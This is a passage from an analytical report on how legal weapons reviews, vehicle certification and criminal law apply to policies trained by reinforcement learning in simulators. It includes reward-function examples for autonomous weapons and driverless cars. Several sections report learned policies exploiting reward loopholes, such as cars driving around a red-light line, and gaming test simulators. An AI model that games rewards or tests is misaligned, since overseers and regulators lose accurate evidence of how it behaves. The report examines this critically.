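Other weights have less legal significance. The gun weights that distinguish Lockheed Martin's two shooters, for example, affect the risk to the aircraft rather than to civilians. Even the penalty for friendly fire may concern the air force more than the legal reviewer, because humanitarian law defines attacks as violence against the adversary.

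It would be better to repeat the legally relevant tests whenever a new policy replaces the approved one than to test only when a setting changes, because settings are an unreliable guide to behaviour. A full review should follow if the results are worse or if anyone has changed a reward term that concerns civilians. With reward conditioning, an operator could change the behaviour without retraining, so the original review should cover every setting the operator can select.

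A simulator that contains no civilians may be acceptable for training some weapons. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) reports that armed forces have generally used autonomous weapons where civilians are absent, against targets such as missiles, radars and warships, but that these constraints are loosening. A policy trained in a simulated sea without civilians could be lawful to use in similar waters, provided the approval limits it to such places.

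A weapon trained in a simulator without civilians needs a new legal review before a navy uses it near a coast with fishing boats, even if nobody has altered the software. The policy was never trained to distinguish fishing boats from warships. The British test clearly covers this case because the use has changed. The US Army rule, as McKee and Colclough describe it, is less clear because it refers to soldiers modifying a system, and here they have modified nothing. The earlier test results would also provide no evidence about harm to civilians, because a simulator without civilians records zero civilian casualties whatever the policy does.

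**Engineers add a new pool of simulated opponents.** McKee and Colclough discuss a similar case from a May 2025 symposium, in which an enemy puts tyres on its tanks and autonomous weapons no longer recognise them as military. A software update solves the problem, but the two officers leave open when retraining on new enemy tactics requires a new review.

The weapon's purpose has not changed, so Buchan's test might not require another legal review. However, a policy that has learned to attack tanks covered in tyres might also attack a lorry carrying tyres to a garage. The reviewers should therefore test it against civilian vehicles, including some that resemble the new disguise. If the approved error rate is 1 in 100, they would need 299 independent tests without an error to show with 95 per cent confidence that the drone meets it, by the same calculation used for near misses. A simulator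 could run these within hours. If the drone passes and still attacks only the approved kinds of target, a short check by a lawyer should be enough. Retraining a dogfighting policy that never operates near civilians against new opponents would raise fewer legal questions, though the air force would still want to know whether it flies more dangerously.

### Proportionality as a number

A designer could try to write the proportionality rule into the reward for an attack:

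r = A − λH

Here A is the military advantage in points, H is the expected civilian harm and λ (lambda) is the penalty weight. If destroying a radar is worth 10 points, H is measured in civilian deaths and λ is 5, attacking scores above zero as long as the expected number of deaths is below two.

There is a serious argument for writing down an exchange rate between military gains and civilian harm, though many people will find the idea repellent. Any reward function that counts both contains such a rate, whether or not its designers thought about it, and a function that leaves out civilian harm gives that harm a weight of zero. Writing the number down lets a lawyer question it, and a machine would apply it the same way no matter how long it had been operating.

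The main objection is that the law requires a judgement about each attack. A bridge may be vital during an enemy advance and useless a week later, and a number fixed in training can't reflect that change. Buchan leaves the assessment largely to commanders because they know the situation. A commander could enter a value for A before each mission, much as reward conditioning lets an operator choose a driving style. This would help when the target is known in advance, as with the bridge, but not when the weapon finds its own targets.

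Sari (2026), in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*, explains why. Proportionality applies only to attacks on military objectives, so somebody has to verify the target before anyone can assess proportionality. If an operator tells a drone to find any vehicle of a certain type, nobody knows at launch which vehicle it will find or who will be standing next to it. Sari attributes to the ICRC the view that people must complete verification before launch, but thinks the duty continues until the system has identified the actual target. On both views, a weight chosen in a simulator months earlier is set too early to count as the proportionality assessment.

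Reinforcement learning creates a further problem because it trains a policy to maximise the total reward over an episode. Suppose an attack causes so much civilian harm that it loses 3 points, but it clears the way for another attack worth 5 points two seconds later. At ten steps per second and a discount factor of 0.99, the later gain is worth about 4.1 points at the time of the first attack, so the policy attacks. At a discount factor of 0.9, the gain is worth only about 0.6 points, and the policy holds back. The protocol counts only a "concrete and direct" military advantage, but in training the discount factor determines how remote an advantage can be and still affect the decision. Discounting also discourages waiting, although the duty to take precautions may require an attacker to wait until fewer civilians are nearby.

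A penalty weight can still help make a policy more cautious. Designers could set it high so that the policy declines doubtful attacks, add a hard limit outside the policy, and have a person decide whether to approve each remaining attack. A reviewer could reasonably reject a weapon meant for use near civilians if the weight were zero. But a high weight would not show that any particular attack was lawful.

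### Contractors, secrecy and speed

Much of the information a reviewer needs belongs to the company that built the weapon. Goussac and Liivoja found that contracts and proprietary rights can prevent companies from sharing it with governments. A company may well regard its reward function as a trade secret. A government can demand access before it signs the purchase contract, when it has the most leverage. But its lawyers have to know by then that they will want the reward function and a description of the simulator.

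The company may not know where every setting in a weapon's simulator came from either. Afina points out that armed forces also use open-source code, whose contributors may be impossible to trace. A setting could come from someone who chose it for an unrelated experiment, just as researchers on self-driving cars have reused Gigaflow's weights.

States often keep their legal reviews secret. Buchan accepts that there are legitimate security reasons for this, but notes that secrecy leads to uneven standards and to doubts about whether some states review weapons rigorously or at all. Outsiders can't tell whether any reviewer has asked to see a reward function. Goussac and Liivoja suggest that states could disclose how they conduct reviews without revealing the results. Even a published checklist that included the training scenarios would give other governments and the public some information.

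Rapid software updates are hard to reconcile with careful legal review. McKee and Colclough write that armies may need to update AI targeting software in hours, while the US Army sends its legal reviews to a single office at headquarters, which they call "a single point of failure". They propose letting legal advisers in the field conduct preliminary reviews, with higher authorities giving final approval as the weapon matures. Alternatively, headquarters could approve a base system and lawyers in the theatre of war could review modifications. They also suggest a fast-track board that would use AI to sort and prioritise cases.

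Buchan doubts that field commanders and their legal advisers have the necessary technical knowledge or access to people who have it. That is a strong objection to letting a brigade's lawyer review a new neural network alone. It is weaker against the base-system option if headquarters decides in advance which tests every update must pass. The field lawyer would then have to confirm that the update passed those tests and that the unit will use the weapon only where the approval allows. Headquarters would still have to approve any new simulator, because good test results wouldn't show the lawyer that the simulated streets were empty.

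## Certification of aircraft and road vehicles

A weapon can pass a legal review and still be unsafe to fly, and civilian cars do not need one. The usual safeguard for both is certification, a formal finding by an authority or the maker that a product meets set safety requirements. An authority can examine the finished product's behaviour, the process used to make it, or the simulator that supplied the evidence.

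In the case of the engineer who halved the penalty for passing close to cyclists, an inspector examining behaviour would measure how much room the cars leave. One examining the process would look for a record of the change and the name of whoever approved it. One examining the simulator would check whether its cyclists swerve around potholes as real ones do. Only the inspector examining the process would have a reason to open the settings file, and even that inspector might check only the signature.

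### Aircraft software and its requirements

Aviation authorities examine how software is developed because testing alone can't show that it is reliable enough. In a large airliner, a failure that would probably destroy the aircraft should occur less than about once in a billion flight hours, and nobody can fly a prototype for that long. The main standard for airborne software, DO-178C, therefore sets out how to develop the software. RTCA, a US standards body, published the standard in 2011, and both the Federal Aviation Administration and its European counterpart accept it.

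Engineers start from a requirement for the whole system, such as that the autopilot disconnects when the pilot pushes hard on the controls. They break it down into detailed software requirements, write code for each one and test the code against it. A reviewer must be able to trace every requirement to its code and every piece of code back to a requirement. For the most critical software, the tests must also exercise every decision in the code and show that each condition in a decision can change the decision's outcome.

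A learned policy breaks these links. One of the Tartu networks has about 600,000 adjustable numbers, and no engineer can say which of them make the car give way to pedestrians. The code that runs such a network is short and performs nearly the same multiplications and additions in every situation, so a few tests could exercise all of it and still reveal almost nothing about how the machine behaves.

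DO-178C also requires the maker to show that a development tool works correctly if the tool could insert an error into the flight software and nobody fully checks its output. A training simulator seems to fit this description. But a tool works correctly if it meets its specification. The AlphaDogfight simulator could have applied its damage rule perfectly and still trained aircraft to pass within 100 feet of each other.

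Colonel Valpiani of the Test Pilot School said in 2024 that there was no pathway to flight certification for an aircraft controlled by machine learning, according to Breaking Defense's *In a 'world first,' DARPA project demonstrates AI dogfighting in real jet*. The X-62A could fly anyway because it was a research aircraft with a safety pilot on board. No authority appears to have created a general pathway for certifying learned flight control since.

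### Learning assurance

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) is working on an alternative called learning assurance. Where a maker can't trace requirements to code, it would trace them to the training data, the training process and tests of the trained model. EASA's terms of reference, *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, base the work on an earlier concept paper about machine learning. The applicant defines the system's operating conditions and the data needed for training. It then checks the data, trains the model, verifies it, and verifies it again on the computer that will run it in flight. That last check would catch the problem Lockheed Martin had when its networks gave slightly different results on different chips.

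In a 2026 paper for other aviation authorities, EASA lists controls on how developers collect, select and label data, and on how well the data represent real operations. In the concept paper, EASA also asks applicants to record their choice of loss function and explain how it relates to the system's performance. A loss function is the formula that measures a model's errors as it learns from examples. It is the closest counterpart to a reward function in any of these regimes, so an extended framework would have an obvious place for reward functions.

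EASA's first formal proposal on AI in aviation, published in November 2025, covers supervised learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples, and unsupervised learning, in which it finds patterns in unlabelled data, according to Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025). A drone blog, 120magl's *Future Trends in UAS Technology*, lists reinforcement learning under future-proofing. The proposal is also limited to systems that assist people or work with them. Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* describes a further level, advanced automation, which would include a pilotless aircraft that makes its own decisions. A drone with a policy trained by reinforcement learning is therefore outside the proposal because of both its learning method and its autonomy.

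Rules about data will need to be adapted somewhat to cover reinforcement learning, because the policy produces its own data by acting in the simulator and there is no fixed data set to inspect. Whether those data are representative depends on the map, the other road users, the mix of scenarios and what the policy has learned so far. Switching off the traffic lights in half of the Tartu episodes was in effect a decision about which data to select, but an inspector who asked only for a data set would not have found it.

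### Military airworthiness and accredited simulations

US military aircraft don't need a civil certificate. Each service has its own airworthiness authority, and a Defense Department handbook, MIL-HDBK-516, lists the criteria. An aircraft is airworthy if it can take off, fly and land safely in an approved configuration and within approved limits. An airworthiness engineer would check whether a trained policy could overstress the wings, but has no reason to check how its training weighed friendly losses against kills.

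Near misses fall in between, because they endanger the aircraft but the training rules govern the minimum distance between aircraft. If a service treats near misses as a hazard, its safety procedure requires an official to formally accept the remaining risk, and the greater the risk, the more senior the official. This could make a particular official answerable for the effects of a reward function, but only if somebody has noticed the hazard.

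The Pentagon has a separate procedure for simulators. Verification checks whether a simulator does what its specification says, and validation checks whether it represents the world well enough for its intended use. Accreditation is the official decision that the simulator is acceptable for a specific purpose. A simulator that is adequate for comparing eight teams in a contest may be unfit for training a policy that will fly near people. Anyone who had to accredit the AlphaDogfight simulator for training would probably have asked what happens when two aircraft collide. In practice, accreditation mostly covers simulations that support tests and purchasing decisions, so a contractor's training simulator may never go through it.

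### European approval of driverless cars

In the European Union, an authority must approve a type of vehicle before the maker can sell it. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) sets the approval rules for fully automated vehicles. The rules cover the vehicle's behaviour, the maker's processes and the simulators used to test the vehicle.

Some of its rules on behaviour are as exact as a reward function. At speeds of up to 60 km/h, the car must avoid hitting a visible pedestrian who crosses at up to 5 km/h. When the car turns across or into traffic that has priority, the other driver should not normally have to slow down. In dense traffic the car may pull out closer, but the gap must still be safe for a driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react and brakes at no more than 3 metres per second squared. Officials have published these figures, so anyone can object to them, whereas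 in self-play the cars learn such margins by driving among one another. In tests on simulated roads in Tartu, the car with priority gave way 59 per cent of the time.

The authority must carry out or witness physical tests, and it chooses the combinations of speed, road curvature and obstacles. It can't approve a car on simulation alone. The tests must also confirm that the car is reasonably cooperative and doesn't behave unpredictably, which leaves the authority some room for judgement.

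The European Commission requires the manufacturer to show how it arrived at the logic of the automated driving system (ADS). For a learned policy, this surely covers the reward function, although the regulation doesn't mention rewards. Manufacturers can keep confidential safety analyses on their own premises, where officials may inspect them. A company therefore couldn't easily withhold its reward function as a trade secret, but officials don't have to ask for it.

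The authority also audits the company's safety management system, the procedures the company uses to find and control risks. It checks that the company developed the car by the method it had declared. A company that declared a procedure for changing reward weights and followed it when halving the cyclist penalty could pass this audit. The authority would have to use the tests to judge whether the halved penalty was enough.

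Two lesser provisions could matter for learned policies. Manufacturers must declare any automated driving function in the vehicle, even a disabled one. A reward-conditioned network can drive aggressively or carefully depending on the reward it is conditioned on, and an authority could reasonably treat the aggressive driving as a disabled function. Manufacturers must also explain how each input affects the car's behaviour. With a neural network they can do this only roughly, because the effect of one input depends on all the others.

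If a supplier trains the policy, the manufacturer must make arrangements, such as a contract, to ensure that the supplier's safety management also meets the rules. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) amends the rules to extend this duty from suppliers to every organisation involved in developing, making or deploying the system, including service providers and parts of the manufacturer's own organisation.

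### How a simulator becomes credible

The EU regulation accepts simulated tests as evidence only if the simulator passes an assessment. The European Commission lists five properties to examine: what the simulator can do and what risks are involved, how accurately it reproduces real data, whether its data and algorithms are sound, what training its users need, and whether it suits the vehicle and its operating conditions.

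The manufacturer first describes the simulator's assumptions and limits. It tests the code for errors and studies how sensitive the results are to each input. Then it runs the same scenarios in the simulator and on a track, compares the results and justifies the difference it will tolerate. If a simulated car stops from 50 km/h in 12 metres and the real one needs 13, the manufacturer must explain why the extra metre doesn't matter for that test. It must also keep every version of the simulator that produced evidence for the approval, and be able to rerun random scenarios with identical results. This process defines the "envelope" of conditions within which the authority will rely on the simulator.

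Simulated braking distances are easy to compare with reality, but the behaviour of simulated drivers is not. Distelzweig and colleagues tested their learned policy on the same roads with different simulated drivers. In difficult scenes, it scored 59 out of 100 among other drivers trained by self-play, 45 among simple car-following drivers and 40 among cautious learned drivers. A manufacturer that could choose the simulated drivers for its approval tests could improve its score by almost half without changing the car.

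The assessment applies to simulators that supply evidence. The regulation defines a simulation toolchain as tools that support the validation of the system, so a simulator used only for training falls outside it. This exclusion is odd because, under the regulation, scrutiny of a simulation tool should depend on the consequences for human safety and on how much the simulated results influence the driving system, and no tool influences a learned policy more than the simulator that trained it. Assessing only the test simulator might also miss differences between it and the training simulator, such as the different definitions of a red-light violation in Tartu and CARLA.

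### The UN rules and safety cases

The UN's World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations adopted common rules for driverless vehicles on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). AUTOCRYPT's *The UN GTR for ADS* describes two versions of the rules with the same technical requirements. UN Regulation 185 is for countries that approve vehicles before sale and recognise each other's approvals. Countries can write Global Technical Regulation 26 into their own law, even if manufacturers there certify their own vehicles.

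Both versions require a safety case, which Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes as a structured, evidence-based argument that a vehicle is safe enough for the market. For instance, a company might claim that its cars leave cyclists enough room, argue that the cars pass cyclists in simulation as they do on real roads, and supply the measurements. Japan's representative told the forum that the drafts relied more on safety management, safety cases and monitoring in service than on strict tests with pass marks, according to *Information on the amendments introduced* on GlobalAutoRegs, a website that collects UN working papers.

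This approach gives inspectors more chance to ask about training, because a safety case for a learned policy is hard to write without describing how it learned. It also leaves a lot to the company that writes the safety case. As a check, assessors can use the safety case to choose scenarios for their own tests. A European Commission proposal, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, would allow these tests to take place in a simulator, provided they stay within what it can do. Another proposed addition, set out in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), would have manufacturers document the scope and limitations of each simulation toolchain.

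The governments involved already see gaps. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the United Kingdom pointed out in September 2026 that Regulation 185 lacks provisions for assessing some of its requirements. In October, Japan proposed a review of systems in which a single AI model does everything from perception to decisions, because it is hard to tell why they act as they do or what caused an accident. A new working group is due to start on 7 December and deliver draft amendments by January 2029.

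The Netherlands has suggested that each manufacturer run an AI management system covering data, model development, testing and changes to the model. Authorities would audit the system, and manufacturers would not need a new approval for each model update. This suggestion would reach training choices most directly, because changes to a reward weight would go through a formal procedure. But authorities would lose an occasion to examine the retrained policy, so the proposal could weaken oversight if the audits were superficial.

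Two voluntary standards go into more detail on machine learning. UL 4600, a US standard, lists topics that a safety case for an autonomous product must address, including training data and development tools, but sets no pass mark. ISO/PAS 8800, which the International Organization for Standardization published in 2024, covers AI in road vehicles. It treats a data set much like a safety-related component, with its own requirements, design, checks and maintenance. Developers could treat a training simulator the same way by specifying which situations it should contain and checking that it does. Neither standard sets an acceptable ratio between a collision penalty and a reward for progress.

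### Britain and the United States

Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the government can authorise a vehicle as self-driving if it can travel safely and legally without a person controlling or monitoring it. "Legally" means with an acceptably low risk of committing a traffic offence. A statement of safety principles will guide these decisions and must aim for self-driving cars to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. A car that got past a red light by driving in the oncoming lane should fail, regardless of how its reward function treated red lights. The Act has no specific provision on rewards or simulated training, but a company must take responsibility for each authorised vehicle, and the government can require information from that company.

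The United States does not require government approval of road vehicles before sale. Manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet federal safety standards, and none of these standards covers how well an automated system drives. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) can investigate a suspected defect after sale, demand documents and order a recall.

In early 2022, after discussions with NHTSA, Tesla recalled about 54,000 cars because its test software for automated driving let them roll through all-way stop junctions at up to 5.6 miles per hour if nobody seemed to be nearby. Tesla switched the function off through a software update. The function had been on public roads since October 2020, and it was easy to identify because engineers had written it as a named feature. A reward can lead to the same kind of choice. The Tartu cars also drove past stop signs at empty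 junctions, but their software contains no such feature to switch off.

Recent federal changes don't add a check on training. In 2025, NHTSA eased some crash-reporting duties and simplified exemptions for vehicles without conventional controls. According to GlobalAutoRegs, in July 2026 it invited comments on new guidance that may include chapters on safety cases and advanced testing methods. The comment period runs until July 2027, and the guidance will be voluntary.

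Firlej and Taeihagh (2020) observed in *Regulating human control over autonomous systems* that state legislatures have written most of the specific rules for automated vehicles. California requires permits for testing and for commercial use, and in 2025 its motor vehicle department proposed requiring a safety case in permit applications. Since July 2026, the state's police have been able to issue a notice to the company when a driverless car breaks a traffic law. A notice doesn't explain why the car broke the law, but twenty notices for the same offence would give the state good reason to ask how the car was trained.

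### What applies in December 2026

The UN forum has adopted Regulation 185, but new UN regulations normally take effect about seven months after adoption. Those adopted on 24 June 2020 took effect on 22 January 2021, and on the same timetable Regulation 185 would take effect in January 2027, although Autonomous Vehicle International reported that it would do so in around a month. The global technical regulation has no effect on manufacturers until a country adopts it.

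| Regime | Position in early December 2026 | What the authority examines | Would it see the reward function? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civil aircraft software | In use | Behaviour and process | Perhaps, but DO-178C offers no way to judge it |
| EASA's AI framework | Proposal | Process, including training data | Not yet |
| US military airworthiness | In force | Behaviour and process, with separate accreditation of simulators | Only if an engineer asks |
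| EU Regulation 2022/1426 | In force | Behaviour, process and test simulator | Possibly, at the manufacturer's premises |
| UN Regulation 185 | Adopted, probably in force from January 2027 | Behaviour, process and test simulator | Possibly, through the safety case or an audit |
| UK Automated Vehicles Act | Law, with the full system planned for late 2027 | Behaviour and the responsible company | Only if the government asks |
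| US federal rules | In force | Behaviour, mostly after sale | Only in an investigation |
| California permits | In force | Behaviour and the company's plans | Unlikely |

The EU rules still limit a manufacturer to registering 1,500 fully automated vehicles of one type per year, except for cars that drive themselves only to park. The European Commission lifted the limit for those cars in March 2026.

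### The distance a test would need

Suppose an authority wants to be 95 per cent confident, from driving alone, that a car causes less than one death per 100 million kilometres. If fatal crashes happen independently and at a constant rate λ per kilometre, the chance of driving n kilometres without one is e^(−λn). The authority needs this chance to be at most 5 per cent when λ is one in 100 million:

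e^(−n/100,000,000) ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ 100,000,000 × ln 20 ≈ 300 million km

A hundred cars driving day and night at 40 km/h would take about eight and a half years to cover the required distance. If one fatal crash happened, that distance would rise to about 474 million kilometres. The European Commission suggests a stricter limit of one death per 10 million hours of operation. At an average of 40 km/h, that is one death per 400 million kilometres, and demonstrating this rate would take 1.2 billion kilometres without a death.

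A large fleet can cover such distances once it is in service. Waymo reported 127 million miles (about 204 million kilometres) without a human driver by September 2025, but these came from many versions of its software. Strictly speaking, the count starts again whenever engineers retrain the policy, because a different policy drove the earlier kilometres.

A simulator as fast as Gigaflow could cover 300 million kilometres in about two days, but the resulting fatality rate would be for the simulated world. If the simulator leaves out one cause of fatal crashes, such as children running out from behind parked vans, no amount of simulated driving will show how the car responds to it.

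One way around the problem is to count events that happen more often than deaths. The European Commission tested such indicators on recordings of ordinary American drivers that included 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes, according to GlobalAutoRegs. Distance to the vehicle ahead scored 0.883 at separating crashes from normal driving, which means that a random crash would rank as more dangerous than a random stretch of normal driving about 88 per cent of the time. Time to collision scored 0.832. These figures describe human drivers, and the indicators would need new evidence for each kind of driver, because a learned policy might keep a perfect distance and then fail to recognise an overturned lorry.

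### Whether authorities should look at the training

There is a good case for judging only behaviour. A behavioural standard applies equally whether engineers wrote the driving rules by hand, trained a policy by trial and error or trained it to imitate people. The terms of reference for the new UN group require its proposals to be performance-based and technology-neutral. A rule about reward functions could be out of date within a few years if the industry changed methods.

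Behaviour is also hard to fake with paperwork, since a company can document its training well and still produce a system that drives badly. Inspectors who spend time reading reward formulas have less time for track tests. The experiments with retrained policies showed that training settings do not reliably predict behaviour.

But tests of behaviour can be gamed too. In 2015, US authorities revealed that Volkswagen had programmed diesel cars to recognise an emissions test and pollute less during it. A learned policy can game a test in a milder way without anyone intending to cheat. If developers train it among the same simulated drivers that the authority uses for testing, it may learn to exploit those drivers' habits. Distelzweig and colleagues warn that policies trained by reinforcement learning are particularly prone to this. They also found that a simple program that follows its lane and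 checks for collisions clearly beat leading learned planners on a widely used test, so even a high score earned without such exploitation may be weak evidence of how a car negotiates with other road users.

An authority could reduce this risk by keeping its scenarios secret and using several kinds of simulated driver, but it would still have trouble with rare events. It cannot test a vehicle over 300 million kilometres before approval, so it has to choose a few thousand situations to test. A description of the training helps it choose well, just as it helps a weapons reviewer.

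The training record also helps an authority decide how much of the earlier test evidence still applies after an update. If engineers retrained a policy to recognise a new type of road sign without changing the rewards, the authority might accept most of the earlier results and repeat a sample of the tests. If they halved the penalty for passing cyclists, it should repeat every test that involves cyclists. An authority that sees only the policy's behaviour would have to repeat every test or trust the manufacturer's description of the change.

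Approval should still depend on behaviour, but the authority should use the training record to choose its tests. To do this, it needs the reward function, a list of what the training simulator contains and omits, and a log of changes since the last approval. This would cost the manufacturer little, since a competent developer should already have all three. Inspecting them at the manufacturer's premises would protect its secrets.

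The shortage of qualified inspectors may be a bigger obstacle than secrecy. The EU regulation requires its assessors to know two standards in particular, one on faults in vehicle electronics and the other on hazards from systems that work as designed but are inadequately designed. Loopholes like the one in Tartu resemble the hazards in the second standard, but an assessor could meet the requirement without having trained a policy or read a reward function.

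## Moral responsibility and criminal guilt for training choices

Certification records can show who approved a machine, but not whether anyone deserves blame or punishment when it kills someone it shouldn't have, and some philosophers argue that nobody does.

### The responsibility gap

Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, made this argument about learning machines in general, and Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, made a similar one about weapons. In outline it runs:

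1. A person deserves blame for an outcome only if they had enough control over it and could foresee it.
2. Nobody controls or can foresee what a learning machine will do.
3. So nobody deserves blame for what it does.

Matthias starts with ordinary machines, whose manuals describe what they will do. The operator is therefore responsible for using the machine, and the manufacturer is responsible if it doesn't work as described. No manual can fully describe a machine that keeps learning. In one of Matthias's examples, a lift that adapts to the traffic in an office tower leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and the executive misses a business meeting. The manufacturer could not have predicted this, because the lift had changed its own program since installation.

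Sparrow imagines an autonomous aircraft that bombs enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons, even though its sensors worked and its orders were proper. Sparrow argues that the programmers could not control the choices of a machine that learns from experience. Punishing the commander would mean punishing someone for the machine's choices, and punishing the machine makes no sense because it cannot suffer. Sparrow compares such weapons to child soldiers, who act too independently for their commanders to control but are too young to bear the blame. Since a just war requires that someone can be held responsible for its deaths, Sparrow concludes that using these weapons is unethical.

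Sparrow accepts that negligent designers can be blamed. But if the makers disclose that a weapon may attack the wrong targets, responsibility passes to whoever deploys it anyway.

### What designers can foresee

Matthias's argument about reinforcement learning depends on machines that keep learning in use. The lift keeps learning, but the dogfighting and driving policies stop before deployment, so testers can examine the same policy that will later fly or drive. Matthias accepts that experiments can reveal what a fixed network has learned.

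The table applies the claim about control and foresight to three behaviours from published research and one invented case, the drone that learned to recognise military vehicles by their colour.

| Behaviour | Could designers foresee it? | Would tests reveal it? | Could they correct it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heron's F-16s pass within 100 feet of opponents | Yes, since the score ignored near misses | Yes, in nearly any fight | Yes, with a penalty or a hard limit |
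| Lockheed Martin's F-16s let damaged opponents go | Perhaps, since the team itself had made training fights longer | Yes, against a strong enough opponent | Probably, by retraining |
| Tartu cars drive around the red-light line | Yes, as a well-known kind of loophole | Yes, if someone watches the recordings | Yes, with a penalty that covers the whole junction |
| A drone attacks a green tractor | Only that some misleading cue was likely | Not in the simulator that caused it | Yes, once someone finds it |

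Designers could not have said when the behaviour would occur in any of these cases. Matthias thinks this matters, and remarks in a footnote that statistics about how often a machine errs don't help to assign responsibility because they don't guarantee that it won't err. But people often blame one another for taking risks. They blame a drunk driver for hitting a pedestrian, for example, even though the driver didn't know which pedestrian would step into the road.

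Suppose testers find that a drone fires on surrendering soldiers in 1 of every 200 such encounters. If an army expects 500 of these encounters, and they are independent, the chance of at least one unlawful killing is:

1 − (1 − 1/200)⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 92 per cent

A designer who knows this figure can't name the victim but can foresee that there will probably be one.

Another of Matthias's examples fits the argument badly. A program diagnoses lung cancer in places without a specialist, and its programmer has set it to raise false alarms rather than miss tumours. Matthias concludes that nobody could fairly blame the programmer for a false alarm. That seems right, but only because the programmer made a defensible choice. If the programmer had set the program to miss tumours to save the clinic money, few people would say nobody was in control.

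Even a competent team could not have foreseen some failures or found them by reasonable testing. Nobody deserves blame for these, just as nobody does when a remotely driven Mars vehicle falls into a hole during a sandstorm. Sparrow accepts that accidents happen in war but objects to weapons for which it is typically impossible to hold anyone responsible. The strength of this objection depends on how common the unforeseeable failures are. Most published failures of simulator-trained machines could have been foreseen or found by testing, although that may be because researchers publish the failures they managed to explain.

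### Many hands and the nearest human

Even a foreseeable failure can have no obvious culprit. Suppose a drone trained in simulation fires on surrendering soldiers. One engineer wrote the simulated soldiers' behaviour, another set the rewards, a third chose the tests, a ministry official wrote the requirement and an officer launched the drone. Each can say that someone else should have caught the mistake. Philosophers call this the problem of many hands. *Computing and Moral Responsibility*, an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, observes that assigning responsibility gets harder as the division of a task among people and technical components becomes more complicated.

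When many people contribute to a harm, several of them can each deserve some blame. Blame is hardest to assign when every contribution was small and reasonable on its own. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) divide the responsibility gap into four kinds. In a culpability gap, nobody deserves blame. In a moral accountability gap, nobody can explain what happened. In a public accountability gap, officials can't answer to the public, and in an active responsibility gap, people don't recognise their duties beforehand. A signed log of reward changes would help a great deal in explaining what happened, but it would do little about culpability if six people had each made a sensible decision and the combination was lethal.

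In practice, the blame often goes to the person nearest to the accident. Madeleine Clare Elish, who studies how people work with automated systems, calls such a person a moral crumple zone, after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the passengers, because the person absorbs the blame and protects the technology and its makers. In *Countering the “Humans vs. AWS” Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps*, the international lawyer Marta Bo (2025) cites Elish's work on aviation, where pilots remained responsible as automated systems took over more and more of the flying.

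Training machines in simulators creates new cases of this kind. Someone who sets a reward-conditioned car to "careful" knows little about the training run's other settings. The commander whom the US Senate bill would make accountable for every engagement could be in the same position.

### Whether institutions create the gap

Filler (2026) argues in *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare* that any accountability gap exists because an institution chose it or allowed it through neglect, not because the technology created it. Filler compares AI to a "moral car wash", in which confidence scores and validation procedures let leaders feel that a killing was technically authorised rather than their own decision. Filler's model is the US Navy's rule for ships. The navy removes a captain whose ship has a negligent collision, even if the captain was asleep at the time, because the captain was responsible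 for building a crew that could act properly without supervision.

Filler argues that as weapons become too fast for anyone to intervene, responsibility shifts to the people who design the constraints and authorise their use. Filler also distinguishes traceability from accountability. A log can be used to reconstruct how a system reached its output, but a person still has to answer for that output.

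An armed force can decide in advance who will answer for a drone's training, and dismiss that person if it goes badly, which is a good reason to think accountability is possible. *Institutionalizing proxy responsibility* proposes a related arrangement for decisions to go to war, in which one actor takes responsibility for the decisions of another actor or a machine.

The reply is weaker against Sparrow, who objects that such an arrangement may be unjust. The sleeping captain loses a command as a consequence of holding the post, but doesn't go to prison, because a prison sentence requires personal fault. A commander also can't foresee a weapon's effects without knowing what its simulator contained, so responsibility can shift to those who designed the training only if commanders receive that information.

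In *The Ethics of Responsibility in a World of Military AI* (Ethics & International Affairs, 2026), Elke Schwarz finds most of this debate too narrow. Work on "responsible AI" in armed forces largely concerns compliance with humanitarian law, but a lawful act can still be unethical. Schwarz sees responsibility as a relation between people, in which someone answers to the people affected and regards them as human beings, not data points. Schwarz would ask whether current military choices are likely to lead to a more violent future.

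Filler agrees that legal compliance can't replace judgement, but still thinks that commanders can use AI responsibly. Schwarz's objection has some force against any scheme for reviewing training choices. A team could add surrendering soldiers to its simulator, pass every test and keep a perfect log without asking whether cheap drones will make attacks more frequent, a question that no reward term covers. But the objection gives little guidance to an engineer who has to choose a penalty on a deadline, whereas the law at least sets a minimum.

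### Intent, recklessness and negligence

Criminal law usually requires a guilty act and a guilty state of mind. Bo (2024), in *Are Programmers in or out of Control?*, sets out the states of mind that matter most for programmers. Intent, in its simplest form, means aiming to cause the harm. Recklessness means consciously disregarding a substantial risk, and negligence means failing to notice a substantial risk that one should have noticed.

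An engineer who lowers the training penalty for passing close to cyclists in order to injure them acts with intent. An engineer who knows from tests that the change will probably injure cyclists, and releases it anyway, is reckless. An engineer who never thinks about cyclists, although any competent engineer would, is negligent. Under the Model Penal Code, which many US states have drawn on, a reckless killing is manslaughter and a negligent one is the lesser crime of negligent homicide. German law treats willingly accepting the risk of death as a form of intent. It also punishes negligent killing, so a car engineer could commit a crime through carelessness alone.

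A weapons engineer generally could not commit a war crime through negligence alone. The Rome Statute, the treaty of the International Criminal Court, requires intent and knowledge unless it provides otherwise. The usual justification is that soldiers have to act fast on poor information, so a lower standard would turn many honest mistakes into war crimes. Bo notes that the international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia accepted recklessness as sufficient for indiscriminate attacks under Additional Protocol I, but that lawyers still debate whether it is enough under the Rome Statute. In Bo's view, excluding recklessness would rule out criminal responsibility for programmers in most of the expected cases.

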